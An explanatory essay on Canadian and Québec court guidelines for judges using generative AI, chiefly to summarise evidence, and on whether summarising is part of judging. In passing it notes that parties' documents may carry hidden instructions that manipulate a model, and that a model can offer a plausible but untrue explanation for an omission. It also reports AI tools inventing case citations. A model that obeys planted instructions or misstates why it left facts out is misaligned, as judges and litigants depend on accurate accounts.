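The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, published the second edition of its guidelines on 20 October 2026. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the new edition encourages judges to use AI in ways that fit judicial principles, whereas the first was mainly about awareness of the risks. An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. Judges typically need not disclose that they used AI, just as they need not disclose help from a law clerk or translation software. But courts should be ready to explain what their AI systems do, how they evaluated them and what oversight is in place. A litigant might therefore learn that a court has approved a tool for summarising without learning whether the judge used it in their case.

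Québec's courts are stricter. Their four chief judges signed joint guidelines on 31 August 2026, some months after a newspaper reported that a Québec decision had cited nonexistent cases (CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026)). The guidelines, Cour du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, are recommendations. They allow judges to consider using AI for a "strictly descriptive" summary of testimony, a document or a series of events, with no assessment, interpretation or conclusion. The judge must then check the summary against their own notes, the recording, the transcript or the original document, and may not blame the tool for any error.

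The other conditions leave judges with very little to summarise. Judges should not enter confidential or identifying data, notes on a current case, or anything protected by law or a court order, and they should not submit recordings until the courts have evaluated a tool for that purpose. They should first check the parties' documents for hidden instructions, which can manipulate the model. An optional self-assessment form in the appendix acknowledges that, in practice, very little material connected with a judge's deliberations falls outside these restrictions. Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), complains that the guidelines are clear only about corrections and mechanical mistakes.

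The courts are cautious because they have no approved, secure tool of their own and because, as the guidelines warn, checking can cancel out the time saved. Earlier in 2026, several judges of the Québec Court of Appeal tested legal AI products. The results worried the court enough that it barred judges and staff from using them at the time, its spokesperson told Mach.

### Is choosing what matters part of judging?

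In a statement released by the Cour supérieure du Québec (2026), the chief judges say that generative AI cannot do the work of judging, "même en partie" (even in part). Whether a judge may use an AI summary then depends on whether summarising is part of judging.

The argument that it is starts from the principle that judges decide only on the evidence and the parties' arguments. The Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, calls this a fundamental premise that careless use of AI may challenge. A judge who learns the facts from a summary can't weigh anything it leaves out, so the choice of what to include settles part of the case in advance. In the invented tenancy case, if the judge had relied on a summary of the evidence that left out the 12 days' notice, Harlow could have won even with a correct reading of clause 9.

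Reading the full record afterwards solves only part of the problem. A judge who starts with a summary may treat its themes as the important ones and skim the rest. The Québec guidelines call this risk cognitive anchoring, and the self-assessment form asks judges whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool. Forming their own analysis first would protect judges' independence, but they could no longer use the summary to get to know a long file quickly, which is one of its main attractions.

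The guidelines try to separate summarising from judging by distinguishing two kinds of selection. Descriptive selection means restating who said or wrote what, and in what order, in a way the judge can verify. Normative selection means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible, which only the judge may do.

This distinction is hard to maintain in a short summary, because nobody can reduce a 150-page transcript to two pages without deciding what matters. The shorter the summary, the more such decisions it involves. Shniger calls the distinction unworkable for a different reason, arguing that it wastes AI's ability to point out inconsistencies. A model could list two conflicting answers with their page numbers and leave the judge to decide which to believe. That would be useful and fairly descriptive, but the self-assessment form would probably exclude it, since the form advises against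 asking AI to assess coherence.

A more workable approach would be for the judge to first decide what matters. The judge could ask for every passage in which a witness mentions the notice, with page numbers, and then read those passages. The guidelines already allow something close to this, since a judge may use AI to find information in a particular document or to build a chronology from facts the judge has identified. The index that barristers proposed in the Home Office dispute follows the same idea. The judge would have chosen the question, though a model could still miss a passage, for example if the witness said "the letter" instead of "the notice".

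### Haven't clerks and lawyers always summarised for judges?

Judges already rely on summaries and could hardly manage long cases without them. Rodriguez (2025), a US federal judge, discusses using generative AI in a voting-rights trial with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcripts. He notes that summaries of depositions and transcripts are a standard way to organise testimony, though AI summaries can struggle with some types of information. *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024), the Canadian Judicial Council's first edition, says that a judge may not delegate a decision to a law clerk or a computer program, "regardless of their capabilities", but may use support, such as a clerk's advice on a legal question.

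The comparison with clerks works well for responsibility, because the judge answers for the decision whoever or whatever prepared the summary. It also weakens a common objection, that the parties can't correct an AI summary they never see, because they don't usually see a clerk's memo either.

The comparison with the parties' lawyers is weaker because each side reads the other's submissions. If Harlow's lawyer left out the 12 days, Dunne's lawyer would point it out, but no opposing lawyer checks an AI summary that stays in the judge's office.

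A judge also has better grounds for trusting a clerk than a model. After working with a clerk for months, the judge knows what that clerk tends to miss, and can ask why a memo left out a witness. A model can generate an explanation too, but it may be plausible without giving the real cause of the omission. The vendor may also replace the model without the judge noticing.

The biggest difference is probably scale. A clerk who tends to overlook a certain kind of fact affects the cases of one judge or a few. If hundreds of judges use the same model, the same kind of fact could be missing from summaries in all their courts. Slaw's *Resisting the Echo Chamber* raises a related worry, that judges who start from AI text about the facts or the law gradually become editors rather than authors and reason more alike. The column quotes a senior English judge who fears that standardised prompts and summaries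 will lead to a "gradual drift" towards standardised outcomes.

Most of the column's evidence comes from essays, in which different models repeated the same few arguments while people produced a wider range. A summary has to follow its source, so it has less variety to lose. The column also cites a study of more than 140,000 legal memos in which ChatGPT tended to recommend prosecution, even when prompted from the defence's side. That tendency may not carry over to summaries, because the Swiss experiment on summaries for different readers found only a slight slant in which facts were chosen. One reader of the column suggested measuring whether judgments have cited fewer authorities or used more similar wording since AI drafting began.

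A clerk's summary may itself be an AI summary. In 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, blamed a flawed opinion on an intern's use of generative AI and banned the technology in his chambers (Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025)). Of the 21 Canadian courts that responded to Mach's survey, only three said they had rules on how clerks may use generative AI. British Columbia's Court of Appeal has a sensible rule that clerks may use CanLII's AI summaries to navigate a case or get a quick idea of its relevance, but may not cite them.

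### What have courts punished so far?

Court sanctions have mostly concerned invented authorities. Demir cites a total of 2,203 court matters from the public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. Of these, 1,264 date from 2026. Hicks reports that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

The penalties are often small. The law firm Lavery reports that in *Mata v. Avianca*, the court imposed a $5,000 penalty and required the lawyers to notify their client and the judges they had falsely cited. Lavery also lists a €2,000 award in Italy and a C$500 sanction in Canada's Federal Court. Demir notes that appeal courts in the United States have gone further and referred lawyers to the bar.

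The database provides little evidence of how often summaries are wrong, because it covers only problems that someone noticed in court. A deposition summary normally stays inside the law firm. If it omits an admission, it may lead to a weak cross-examination or a poor settlement, which nobody traces back to the summary.

A recent case comes closer to the problem of unchecked summaries. Demir reports that in October 2026 a US federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The tool was for research, but the author relied on its account of the law much as a reader relies on a summary.

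Felsky and Eltis cite *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a challenge to an immigration decision made with input from AI. The judge reasoned that the decision should be judged on whether it was reasonable, regardless of any use of AI. On that approach, a person could not overturn a decision just by proving that an official read an AI summary. They would have to show that the decision itself was unreasonable, for example because it ignored important evidence. The written reasons might reveal this, but if a fact is missing from them, the person may not be able to tell whether the official rejected it or never saw it.
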